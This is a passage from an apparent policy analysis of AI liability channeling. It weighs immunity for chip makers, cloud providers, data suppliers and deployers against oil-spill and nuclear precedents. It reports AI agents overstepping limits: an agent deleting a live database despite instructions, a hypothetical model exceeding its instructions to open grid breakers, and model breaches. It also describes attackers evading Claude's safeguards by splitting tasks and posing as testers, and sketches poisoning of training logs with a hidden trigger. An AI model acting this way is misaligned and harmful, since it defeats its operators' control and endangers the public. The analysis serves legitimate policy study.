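Liability on the deployer can also change how the developer designs a model, because it affects what the deployer is willing to buy. A developer's liability can affect its suppliers in a similar way. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) studies a rule that makes doctors liable when they rely on an AI tool that performs unequally across groups and a disadvantaged patient receives the wrong treatment. Because the developer changes the design in response to the rule, doctors may overuse the tool when liability is low, underuse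 it at intermediate levels and overuse it again at high levels. At some levels of liability, the rule reduces access to AI for the disadvantaged patients it is meant to protect.

Regulating one company can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI, under a legal minimum safety standard. A weak minimum can leave the final product less safe than no minimum at all, and regulating only one company cannot deliver all the possible gains. Tsoy, who models competition and bargaining more fully, does not find the backfiring effect, so it may depend on the first paper's simpler setup. The finding that both companies need a reason to invest in safety is closer to the rest of the literature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the standard economics of accidents to reach the same conclusion,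 that when several parties can each reduce the harm, one that faces no liability will tend to invest too little.

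## What could each exempted party do to prevent a disaster?

Immunity reduces safety only if an exempted party could have lowered the risk and the developer can't get it to do so by contract. How much a channeling rule reduces safety therefore depends on what chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers and deployers can do, and on what other laws already require of them.

### Chip makers

Few companies make the chips that frontier models need. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent. Chip companies can check where their chips are after a sale, refuse to sell to suspected smugglers, and build security features into the hardware.

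A location check works by timing a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software versions of the check are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But a smuggler with a large data center would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

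The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to have such a safeguard. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March would accept periodic audits instead, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. In November the bill was one of three candidates for inclusion in the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional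 leaders have since agreed to attach three chip-export bills.

None of this would have made the blackout less likely. The chip maker in that example sold its processors legally, so they would have passed every location check. The bill also doesn't restrict how a lawful owner uses the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the bill's clause that it does not require anything that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Researchers have proposed chips that would let regulators detect large training runs, but this would not show them that a model would later exceed its instructions.

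Some chips can keep a model's weights encrypted while working on them, which makes a lawfully trained model harder to steal. Developers can see whether a chip has this feature and pay extra for it, but they have to trust that the design has no hidden flaw. They have little power to demand a warranty from a supplier as dominant as Nvidia, but Nvidia already has a commercial reason to sell secure chips.

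Existing law on chips mostly aims to keep them from China and other rival states. To get an easier license review for Nvidia's H200 chips, sellers to China must describe the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorized remote access, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also list remote users in certain countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The aim, according to BIS (2026), is to keep companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping chips.

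Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data center will use them this way. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. They would need more than four years to do the 10²⁶ operations that the ARCH Act uses to define a frontier developer. The rule therefore covers customers far below the frontier, but it does not cover American developers of any size.

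Lawsuits in Texas are testing whether tort law adds anything to export controls. Ukrainian victims of Russian strikes sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in December 2025 over five attacks that killed dozens of people, according to Techzine's *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles*. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew, or should have foreseen, that intermediaries were passing their chips to Russia. The companies have asked the court to dismiss the claims. They argue that Russia bought many of the parts legally before 2022 and that the plaintiffs haven't shown which parts were in which missile, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes* (2026).

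If plaintiffs won suits against chip makers, the chip makers would have more reason to police resale. Immunity would remove that incentive, which would matter if a developer beyond the reach of American courts trained a dangerous model on smuggled chips. For a lawfully trained model, immunity would remove almost no incentive to prevent a disaster. Making chip makers pay for disasters they could not have prevented would mainly raise the price of computing for everyone who uses the chips, including medical researchers and climate scientists.

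### Cloud providers

The developer's cloud provider often stores the model's weights, and guarding them is probably the most useful thing it can do. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A thief who has broken into the servers could copy that out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the provider caps outgoing traffic from those servers at 1 megabit a second, the theft takes about three months, giving its staff that long to notice. The provider can also restrict which of its employees can reach the machines.

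The developer can buy most of this protection. It is usually a large customer, so it can write limits on outgoing traffic into the contract and hire testers to attempt a theft. But it can't easily watch the provider's staff, and in the blackout it would have learned about the closed security ticket only afterward. The provider has its own reason to be careful, since it might lose other customers if it leaked one customer's secrets. Making the provider liable to victims would help most when the developer has too little to lose, which in the earlier two-precaution example meant less than about $33 billion.

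Other laws add little protection for stored weights. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required cloud providers and their customers to report on security and safety testing for frontier models, but it had not taken effect by March 2026. The November 2026 rule also removed model weights from the list of export-controlled items.

Providers can also check who their customers are and notice very large training runs. This could reveal a frontier developer that nobody knows about, but it does nothing about known ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that providers already collect customers' identities and billing records, but typically can't inspect customers' data or code, by design. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which costs $83 million at $3 an hour. Any provider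 would notice that bill, but a customer that split the run among ten providers would pay each $8.3 million and look much like any other large business.

Splitting a run also makes it harder for software to recognize the work as AI training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Providers can't rely on power use instead, because climate simulations produce a similar pattern. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that providers share information to catch customers who split their work. The warning signs it lists include computer use that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose and large flows of data to a country of concern.

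A channeling rule would make these records more important, because nobody designates a model's developer in advance. If a model of unknown origin caused a disaster, cloud records might be the best evidence of who trained it and therefore whom victims could sue. US administrations have tried since 2021 to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes one proposed rule, and Curl and Rozenshtein still called the requirement "in flux" in March 2026. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS warned cloud providers that they might be accomplices to an export violation if they helped certain foreign companies train a powerful model. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the *AI Diffusion Rule*.

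A cloud provider's role is different when someone other than the developer uses its servers to run an open-weight model. If the customer rents a bare machine and installs the model, the provider can see who is paying and how much traffic leaves, but not what the model is doing. If the provider sells the model as a ready-made service, it is effectively a deployer, because it runs the model itself and can filter requests and block accounts.

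In both cases, the developer that published the weights has no contract with the cloud provider about these customers and no way to withdraw the model. Suppose a criminal uses a rented copy to attack water plants. The cloud provider may be the only company that can stop the attack, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it can cut off a customer immediately. If the provider were immune, it would have less reason to act quickly on a warning, so liability for ignoring clear warnings would add an incentive. Strict liability for whatever customers do might go too far, because it would push providers to inspect everyone's work, which could expose trade secrets.

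### Data suppliers

Developers collect much of their training data from the web and buy the rest, often from companies that pay people to write or label examples. A supplier can check its data for poisoning, remove dangerous technical material, and record where each item came from.

Poisoned data teaches a model to misbehave in particular circumstances. The blackout's data supplier sold old control-room logs. Suppose someone had tampered with them so that a rare error code was always followed by an order to open every breaker. An engineer reading a few hundred pages might see nothing wrong, and the model might learn the pattern. If the supplier had recorded which power company each log came from and who had handled it, the developer could discard the suspect files. The supplier can easily keep such records, but the developer would struggle to reconstruct them after mixing the files with billions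 of others.

Dangerous technical material, such as instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily, is easier to deal with because the developer can filter it out before training. The developer also knows what else the model will learn, so it is probably better placed than any single supplier to decide what to remove. If the developer filters well, more filtering by the supplier adds little, and making only the developer liable works well.

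Contracts should also work for the data that developers buy. Curl and Rozenshtein cite market research that describes two labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, as a duopoly serving roughly a dozen frontier laboratories. A developer can easily negotiate with two suppliers, demand records, and test samples of their data. When a developer collects text from public websites, there may be no supplier to bargain with, and the developer is usually the only party victims could realistically sue.

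Existing law on training data deals mostly with privacy and copyright. Illinois requires consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models trained on data they obtained deceptively. Neither the Illinois law nor the FTC's orders depend on whether the data would make a model dangerous. A law that restricted data because of that danger might face a free-speech challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and sharing information is speech.

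The threat of liability would give data suppliers little extra reason to take precautions, since victims could seldom prove that particular data caused a disaster. In the blackout, nobody could tell whether the logs had made any difference. A supplier that knowingly sold poisoned data would be different, because it would be closer to an attacker than to a careless business.

### Deployers

A deployer decides which systems an agent can access. The blackout's contractor could have let the agent read the grid's instruments and recommend changes without giving it control of the breakers. It could also have required human approval, logged the agent's actions, and prepared a way to cut off its access within seconds. The model's developer could have made the agent less likely to go wrong, but only the contractor and the utility knew what would happen if it did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic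 AI* similarly argues that deployers are often less technically capable than developers but adapt models to the settings where harm occurs.

Human approval has to be selective to work. If an agent asks for permission 500 times a day and each request takes a minute to check, one person needs more than eight hours to check them all, and will probably start approving them unread. If the deployer requires approval only for actions that are hard to undo, there might be 20 requests a day, which a person can read properly.

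An incident in July 2025 depended heavily on a deployer's choices. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a software company that runs its agent on other companies' models. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. A better model might have obeyed Lemkin, but separate databases would have protected his data even if the model disobeyed.

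Access also mattered in the 2026 breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Exclusive developer liability would not have excused either company, because both were running their own models. But any deployer has to take the precautions that failed, such as blocking internet access and acting on an alert, and most deployers have less expertise than OpenAI or Anthropic.

These cases show that deployers' choices can matter, but they don't show how often. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. Failures that stayed inside a company, such as an agent nearly opening the wrong breaker, would mostly be missing from these databases.

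The developer of a closed model could see some of what its customers' agents do, because their requests pass through its servers. It might notice that a customer had given an agent a tool called "open breaker." It would not see whether a person approved each use, or whether the breaker served a laboratory or a city. Checking would mean looking inside each customer's business, which is too expensive for a developer with 100,000 business customers.

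Other laws already require some of these parties to take precautions. The EU's AI Act gives duties to several parties in the supply chain, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as the system's provider. American grid operators must follow federal cybersecurity standards, but their contractors are usually bound only by the terms of their contracts. In most other industries, the main legal pressure to take precautions comes from negligence law, which would no longer apply to the exempted parties under exclusive developer liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that under current rules, the person who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, while whoever designed the faulty memory that caused the error is not. This criticism is fair, but exempting deployers would not fix the problem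 unless the developer had designed the memory.

Liability gives larger deployers more incentive to take precautions. Suppose the contractor needs five people to provide approval around the clock, at a total cost of $1 million a year, and approval cuts the yearly probability of the blackout by 0.3 percentage points. If the contractor has $1 billion to lose and victims always win, approval saves it $3 million a year in expected damages, so it hires the five people. If victims win only one case in four, approval saves $750,000 and the contractor doesn't hire them. A utility with $20 billion to lose would still save $15 million a year at that lower rate, so it would hire them.

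A contractor that is immune from liability for catastrophes may still have a reason to take care, because it is liable for smaller accidents. If requiring approval for risky actions also prevents one local outage every ten years, and each outage would cost the contractor $20 million in damages, the requirement saves it an average of $2 million a year. This is a good argument for limiting immunity to catastrophes, but it applies only when the same precaution prevents both kinds of accident, as this one often would.

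Trout cites Price and Cohen's work on medical AI to support making developers liable. But in a passage that Curl and Rozenshtein quote from the same work, Price and Cohen write that neither the developer nor the hospital "is precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider." This suggests that hospitals, which are deployers, should keep some responsibility.

### Users who intend harm

Someone who deliberately uses a model to attack a power grid is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit. Arnold (2023) argued in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, that liability does not deter people who know they are breaking the law, and that victims may get nothing if the attacker has little money. The attacker should still be liable, but the useful incentives are those for the companies that could have denied the attacker access.

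For a closed model, it is mainly the developer that can detect misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were testing security for a legitimate company. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts. A cloud provider that only rented computers to Anthropic would have been much less likely to recognize the pattern.

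Exclusive liability suits this case fairly well, as long as the law does not excuse the developer because a criminal intervened. Arnold warned that courts might do so under existing law, and recommended strict liability for developers and some deployers after attacks on critical infrastructure. Arnold also warned that if developers were penalized only for stolen weights, a company could avoid the penalty by publishing its weights.

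If the weights are public, the developer can't ban anyone, so the useful precautions fall to whichever company hosts the model for the attacker. Exempting that company from liability would weaken its incentive to take them, as in the water-plant example.

An exclusive-liability statute could also accidentally protect attackers. Suppose a trading company with $5 billion uses an AI agent to shut down part of the grid and profit from the jump in electricity prices. If only the developer is liable, victims can't sue the trading company, even though it caused the harm deliberately and could pay. Nuclear law lets the operator recover from an individual who caused an accident on purpose, but a similar rule may not be enough here, because the wrongdoer is a company and the developer may be insolvent.

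### Which immunity would cost the most

The table ranks the exempted parties by how much making them immune would probably reduce safety. The ranking is for a statute that covers only catastrophes and leaves intentional wrongdoers liable.

| Party | Most useful precaution | Can the developer see it and buy it? | Other legal pressure | Loss from immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Limits on what agents can do; human approval | Rarely, because there are too many deployers | Liability for smaller accidents; some industry rules | Largest |
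| Clouds hosting a stranger's open model | Checking customers; cutting off attackers | No, because they have no contract about these customers | Criminal law; export rules on Chinese customers | Large |
| Clouds renting to the developer | Guarding weights; acting on alarms | Mostly, except for staff conduct | Little that is specific to AI | Moderate, but large if the developer can't pay |
| Data suppliers | Records of where data came from | Mostly, for data that it buys | Privacy and copyright law | Small |
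| Chip makers | Preventing smuggling; encrypting weights in use | Partly | Export controls | Very small for a lawfully trained model |

The chip maker's last place in the ranking is the most certain, because it doesn't depend on guesses about probabilities. A chip maker can take almost no precaution that would affect what a lawfully trained model does. That would change if chips came with controls over how their owners used them, which the Chip Security Act does not require.

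The order of the top two is much less certain. Deployers come first because there are so many of them and their precautions are cheap and varied. But many deployers could not pay for a catastrophe, and smaller accidents already give them some reason to be careful. A large cloud provider could pay, so the threat of liability would influence it more. If most dangerous uses moved to open models, hosting those models would probably become more important than deployment.

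Better monitoring could also move deployers down the ranking. Checking a customer cost $5,000 in the earlier example. If software that reads agents' logs cut that to $500, checking all 100,000 customers would cost $50 million, and a developer facing large enough losses would pay for it. Deployers would still have to share their logs.

Data suppliers are hard to place in the table because their position is based on reasoning about contracts and proof, not on a record of accidents. If developers turned out to be bad at finding poisoned data and suppliers much better at it, suppliers would belong nearer the middle.

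Company filings offer some indirect evidence that exposure to loss changes what companies pay attention to. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. Filings covered the type of risk in 67 percent of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but in only 2 percent of broad social harms, such as damage to the news media, for which victims can seldom hold a company to account. This is what one would expect if companies look hardest at the risks they might have to pay for, though disclosing a risk does not prevent it, and social harms are harder to describe in a filing.

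## Which rules would keep one main payer without full immunity for the rest?

Channeling can make one party the main payer without giving everyone else complete immunity. Oil spill law makes a tanker's owner the main payer but lets victims sue other companies that behave badly enough. Several AI proposals also have a main payer and leave other parties with some financial risk. They differ in how much a careless cloud provider or deployer would risk, and in who pays once the main payer runs out of money.

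### Immunity that a reckless company loses

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention governs oil spills from tankers. Its text appears in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate spill victims. The convention makes the ship's registered owner strictly liable (Article III) and caps the owner's liability at between 4.5 million and 89.8 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), depending on the ship's size (Article V). Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must insure up to the cap. Victims with larger losses can claim from a fund paid for by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Together, the owner and the fund pay up to 203 million SDR per spill, or 750 million SDR (about $1 billion) in countries that have joined a supplementary fund.

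Article III(4) of the tanker treaty bars claims against the crew, the pilot and others who perform services for the ship, and against its charterers, managers, operators and salvors. The Paris Convention gives immunity to everyone except the operator, but the tanker treaty protects only the parties on this list. Whether victims can sue others, such as shipbuilders and cargo owners, depends on national law. Listed parties lose their immunity if they caused the damage intentionally, or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result." Article III(5) preserves any right of recourse the owner has, whether or not a contract provides for it.

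An AI statute could copy both the list of immune parties and the exception. The list could include chip makers and data suppliers, whose immunity would probably reduce safety only slightly, and leave out deployers and cloud providers that host open models from unrelated developers.

The *Erika* oil spill tested the exception. The tanker broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 19,800 tonnes of fuel oil, which fouled some 400 kilometers of coast. The oil company Total had vetted the ship's condition and chartered it through a Panamanian subsidiary. According to La Mattina (2016), in *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case*, the ship dated from 1975 and had changed its name eight times. The owner's liability was capped at €12.8 million.

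In 2008 a French trial court denied Total immunity because the charterer on paper was its subsidiary. In 2010 the appeal court treated Total as the real charterer, found that it had only been negligent, and granted it immunity from civil claims. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal and civil cases, reversed that decision in September 2012, although its advocate-general had argued that Total was not liable at all, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2012).

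According to the CML CMI Database of maritime judgments, the high court found Total reckless because following its own vetting procedures would have revealed that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms and showed signs of more serious defects. The court made Total jointly liable with the ship's inspection company and the heads of the companies that owned and managed the ship, according to IOPC Funds' analysis of the judgment, *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013). The damages came to €203.8 million.

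Total had already paid most of that. After the 2008 judgment, it settled with the civil plaintiffs for €171.5 million without admitting liability, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *French court upholds Total liability in Erika oil spill*. The settlement was 13 times the owner's cap, but victims did not get it through the recklessness exception, which the high court did not apply to Total until 2012.

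La Mattina objects that nobody could have predicted the outcome. Three courts gave three different answers over almost thirteen years, and La Mattina suspects that the courts were looking for more companies to make pay. Governments have since tried to make a similar exception harder to use. According to the Comité Maritime International (2022), an association of maritime lawyers, Spain's Supreme Court had lifted the cap on a shipowner's liability after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain. In 2021 the treaty's member states agreed that the test for lifting the cap is "virtually unbreakable." The *Unified Interpretation on the test for breaking the owner's right*, from the UN's shipping agency (IMO), explains that the test requires something worse than gross negligence and that the crew's behavior doesn't count.

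The 2021 interpretation covers only the owner's cap, but the treaty uses the same words for the charterer's immunity. If those words are read the same way there, Total would probably have kept its immunity. The cloud provider in the blackout would probably keep its immunity too, because an employee closed the security ticket and management may never have heard of it.

Requiring knowledge also rewards companies for not looking for problems. The Cour de cassation got around this by asking what Total's own procedures would have revealed, but that test is hardest on companies that write good procedures. An AI statute could instead list the required checks. For example, it could treat a cloud provider that ignored a serious alarm for a day as knowing what it would have found by investigating.

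Even then, the exception would do little about ordinary carelessness. The cloud provider's $100 million precaution cuts the yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. If the developer can pay only $20 billion, a provider found reckless would owe the other $80 billion. If courts would find the provider reckless in one in ten of the disasters it could have prevented, the precaution saves it an average of $24 million a year, so the provider doesn't take the precaution.

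The exception should add little to insurance costs. Its drafters matched the test for lifting the cap to the misconduct that voids a shipowner's policy, so an insurer would rarely have to pay for a company that had lost its immunity. Victims would then depend on the company's own assets, which would be enough if it were Total or a large cloud provider but not if it were a small contractor.

### One payer with a right of recourse

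Another option is to let victims sue only the developer, and give the developer a statutory right to recover from any company whose carelessness contributed. Bertolini's 2020 study for the European Parliament called the liable party a "single entry point for litigation." India's 2010 law gave nuclear operators a similar right against suppliers. A statutory right would reach companies that have no contract with the developer, such as a cloud provider hosting its open model, unlike the contractual recourse in the nuclear treaties.

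This would work well in the $10 billion blackout, because the developer would pay the victims before the companies argued about their shares.

The $100 billion blackout is harder because the developer goes bankrupt after paying $60 billion. It still has a claim worth about $11 billion against the other two. The statute should reserve that money for victims, since the developer's other creditors might otherwise take some of it. This would raise the victims' recovery to $71 billion. The statute should also let the victims' representative bring the claim, since a bankrupt developer's managers would have little reason to.

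The best objection to recourse is that suppliers would need insurance again, and avoiding duplicate cover is a main reason for channeling. A legislature could limit the problem by capping recourse at, say, $1 billion per company. That cap would be far too low to make the cloud provider take its $100 million precaution, because the provider would need about $33 billion at stake. But it would be high enough to make the blackout's contractor pay for human approval, as long as the developer could usually prove carelessness. Capped recourse therefore suits deployers, whose best precautions are often cheap. The main cost would fall on small deployers, which might have to insure against claims large enough to ruin them.

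### Developers and some deployers

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, recommended a wider group of payers to Congress in 2023. Its head of strategy, Arnold, proposed strict liability for developers and "some deployers" when someone attacks critical infrastructure or uses biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The blackout wasn't an attack, so this proposal wouldn't cover it. It might come under a separate recommendation for strict liability when models act on their own, for example by pursuing their own goals.

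Arnold would also make the companies responsible for AI harms jointly and severally liable. Victims tend to sue the company closest to them, which is often small and had little power to prevent the harm. Joint liability would let victims recover from a richer company, which could then bargain with the others over how to split the cost. Arnold would limit contracts that shift the developer's liability onto others, but would still let developers promise to cover their users' liability. A developer could therefore offer its deployers a form of economic channeling by contract.

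If strict liability covered the contractor as a deployer, the blackout's victims could collect $61 billion without proving negligence, and the rest from the cloud provider if they proved it was negligent. The effect on the contractor matters more than the extra $1 billion. Strict liability would make human approval worth its cost to the contractor even if victims could seldom have proved carelessness.

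The statement is weak because "some" doesn't specify which deployers are included, so every company that might be included would want insurance. A legislature could limit the rule to deployers that give an agent control over critical infrastructure, which would include the contractor but not a dentist who uses a chatbot to book appointments. Even then, joint liability could make a slightly careless utility pay for most of the developer's mistake so that victims are compensated in full when the developer can't pay.

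### Making other developers cover the shortfall

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, which make insurance companies pay the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

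Suppose four other developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. After the $100 billion blackout, they would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion respectively. Victims would recover everything without proving a case against the cloud provider, as long as the four could pay at a time when investors were probably selling every AI stock.

The rule could also improve safety. As before, a developer with only $20 billion to lose won't buy the cloud provider's $100 million precaution. But its competitors would owe the other $80 billion, so the precaution would save them a combined $240 million. The five companies would gain by buying it together. Getting them to agree would be hard, because the competitor with the smallest share saves only $24 million and would rather let the others pay. Friedman expects developers to reach joint safety agreements or form a mutual insurer,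 and suggests an antitrust exemption to make this easier.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman's simplest proposal is to make the others pay only when the responsible developer has nothing left, so that the developer has as much to lose as before. But Friedman also thinks a developer close to a safety breakthrough might be worth saving, and so considers making the others pay for damages above a fixed amount. This could weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. With a $10 billion threshold, the developer in the blackout would have $10 billion at stake instead of $60 billion, and neither precaution in the earlier example would be worth buying. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the developer could ever repay them.

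A more serious problem is that the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. Friedman says that safer companies would owe less, but under this formula two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one had much better safeguards. The formula would also have to include audit results, and someone would have to do those audits.

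Friedman also concedes that the rule does little if courts rarely hold developers liable. It works best when combined with strict liability. The rule weakens one argument against immunity for suppliers, because victims would no longer need a supplier's money to be compensated in full, but it doesn't settle whether suppliers should be immune.

### Immunity with direct regulation

A legislature could also give suppliers full immunity but require them to take precautions. Cloud providers would have to guard model weights and check their customers, chip makers would have to check where their chips went, and those that didn't would pay fines. Nuclear law combines channeling with safety regulation in much the same way.

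Fines can work even if they are much smaller than liability for a catastrophe, because inspectors can catch violations before a catastrophe happens. If a cloud provider that skipped its $100 million annual precaution had a one-in-five chance of being caught each year, a fine of just over $500 million would make the precaution worth taking.

However, the regulator has to know which precautions to order. It could require a cloud provider to review every serious alarm, but it would struggle to make employees do so carefully. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) warns that building monitoring into chips would create a security weakness in all of them, and at worst a way for the government to watch everyone's computing. It might also drive some users to an underground market. But Ball supports a narrower proposal from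 other researchers to give data centers faster federal permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

This approach would do little about deployers, who are too numerous and varied for one set of rules. It would also add nothing to the $60 billion that victims of the large blackout recover. It makes most sense for the developer's cloud provider and chip makers, because a regulator can spell out their main precautions.

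### Shielding the developer instead

Ball's own proposal nearly reverses channeling. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, meet its standards and pass an annual audit. In return, victims could not sue it in tort when someone else misused its model. The developer would lose this shield if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which is a lower bar than the 2021 reading of the tanker treaty sets. If a private body was too lax, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose the shield, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

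Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Nobody sues the phone company when a swindler uses a phone. Ball thinks almost any misuse of a model could count as foreseeable, since intelligence is involved in everything people do. Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever is richest. For example, Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran partly on an Anthropic model, and Ball thinks victims of a deployed Manus agent would find Anthropic the easiest target regardless of its share of the blame. Litigation is also wasteful, since by most estimates only about half of the money awarded reaches victims.

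The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because a phone company doesn't listen to calls, while the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and refuse to help, as Anthropic did when it banned the hackers who were using Claude. Ball also points out that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in the country. In Ball's plan, yearly audits would have to take the place of that regulation.

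The shield would hurt victims most when the person misusing the model had no money. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down the grid, victims could not collect from a developer with $60 billion unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. They would have to find a careless deployer or cloud provider to sue instead.

The shield wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a suit over the Hugging Face breach. The blackout is less clear because the model went beyond its instructions, which sounds like a malfunction, but the developer would argue that the contractor had misused it by removing human approval. Victims' ability to sue the developer might depend on whether that counts as misuse.

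Ball offers a variation that would avoid much of this. The shield could apply only to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the law could either presume that the developer had been careful and let victims prove otherwise, or remove the shield entirely. If it removed the shield, Ball's plan would be compatible with a strict liability law for catastrophes, such as the ARCH Act, because the two would cover different accidents.

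### Comparing the rules

The table compares these rules with full channeling. "Suppliers" includes cloud providers, chip makers and data suppliers.

| Rule | Whom victims can sue | What suppliers face | Effect on insurance | Developer's incentive | Others' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full channeling | Developer | Only what they accept by contract | One policy, no duplication | Strong, up to what it can pay | Only what the developer buys |
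| Immunity lost through recklessness | Developer, and anyone reckless | Rare but very large claims | Little duplication | Same as full channeling | Strong against ignoring known dangers, weak against carelessness |
| One payer with recourse | Developer | Claims from the developer | Some duplication, less with a cap | Slightly weaker, since it recovers part of the loss | Enough for cheap precautions |
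| Strict liability for developers and some deployers | Both, without proof of carelessness; others with it | Negligence claims, possibly for the whole loss | Most duplication | Strong, up to what it can pay | Strong for deployers that can pay; moderate for suppliers |
| Shared residual liability | Developer; its competitors pay the shortfall | Depends on the rest of the law | Developers need cover for one another's disasters | Unchanged if competitors pay last | Competitors gain a reason to watch one another |
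| Immunity with regulation | Developer | Inspections and fines | Same as full channeling | Same as full channeling | Strong for precautions a regulator can specify |
| Shield for certified developers | Users, deployers and suppliers; for misuse, the developer only if grossly negligent or worse | Ordinary liability | Developers need less cover, deployers more | Mostly from audits | Strong for deployers that can pay |

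Some of these rules would work better together. If the developer's four competitors had paid $40 billion after the blackout, the law could give them the developer's right of recourse against the careless cloud provider and contractor. Unlike a bankrupt developer, they would have the money and a strong reason to pursue those claims, which could reduce their own bill by about $11 billion. Victims would not be involved in that dispute because they would already have been paid.
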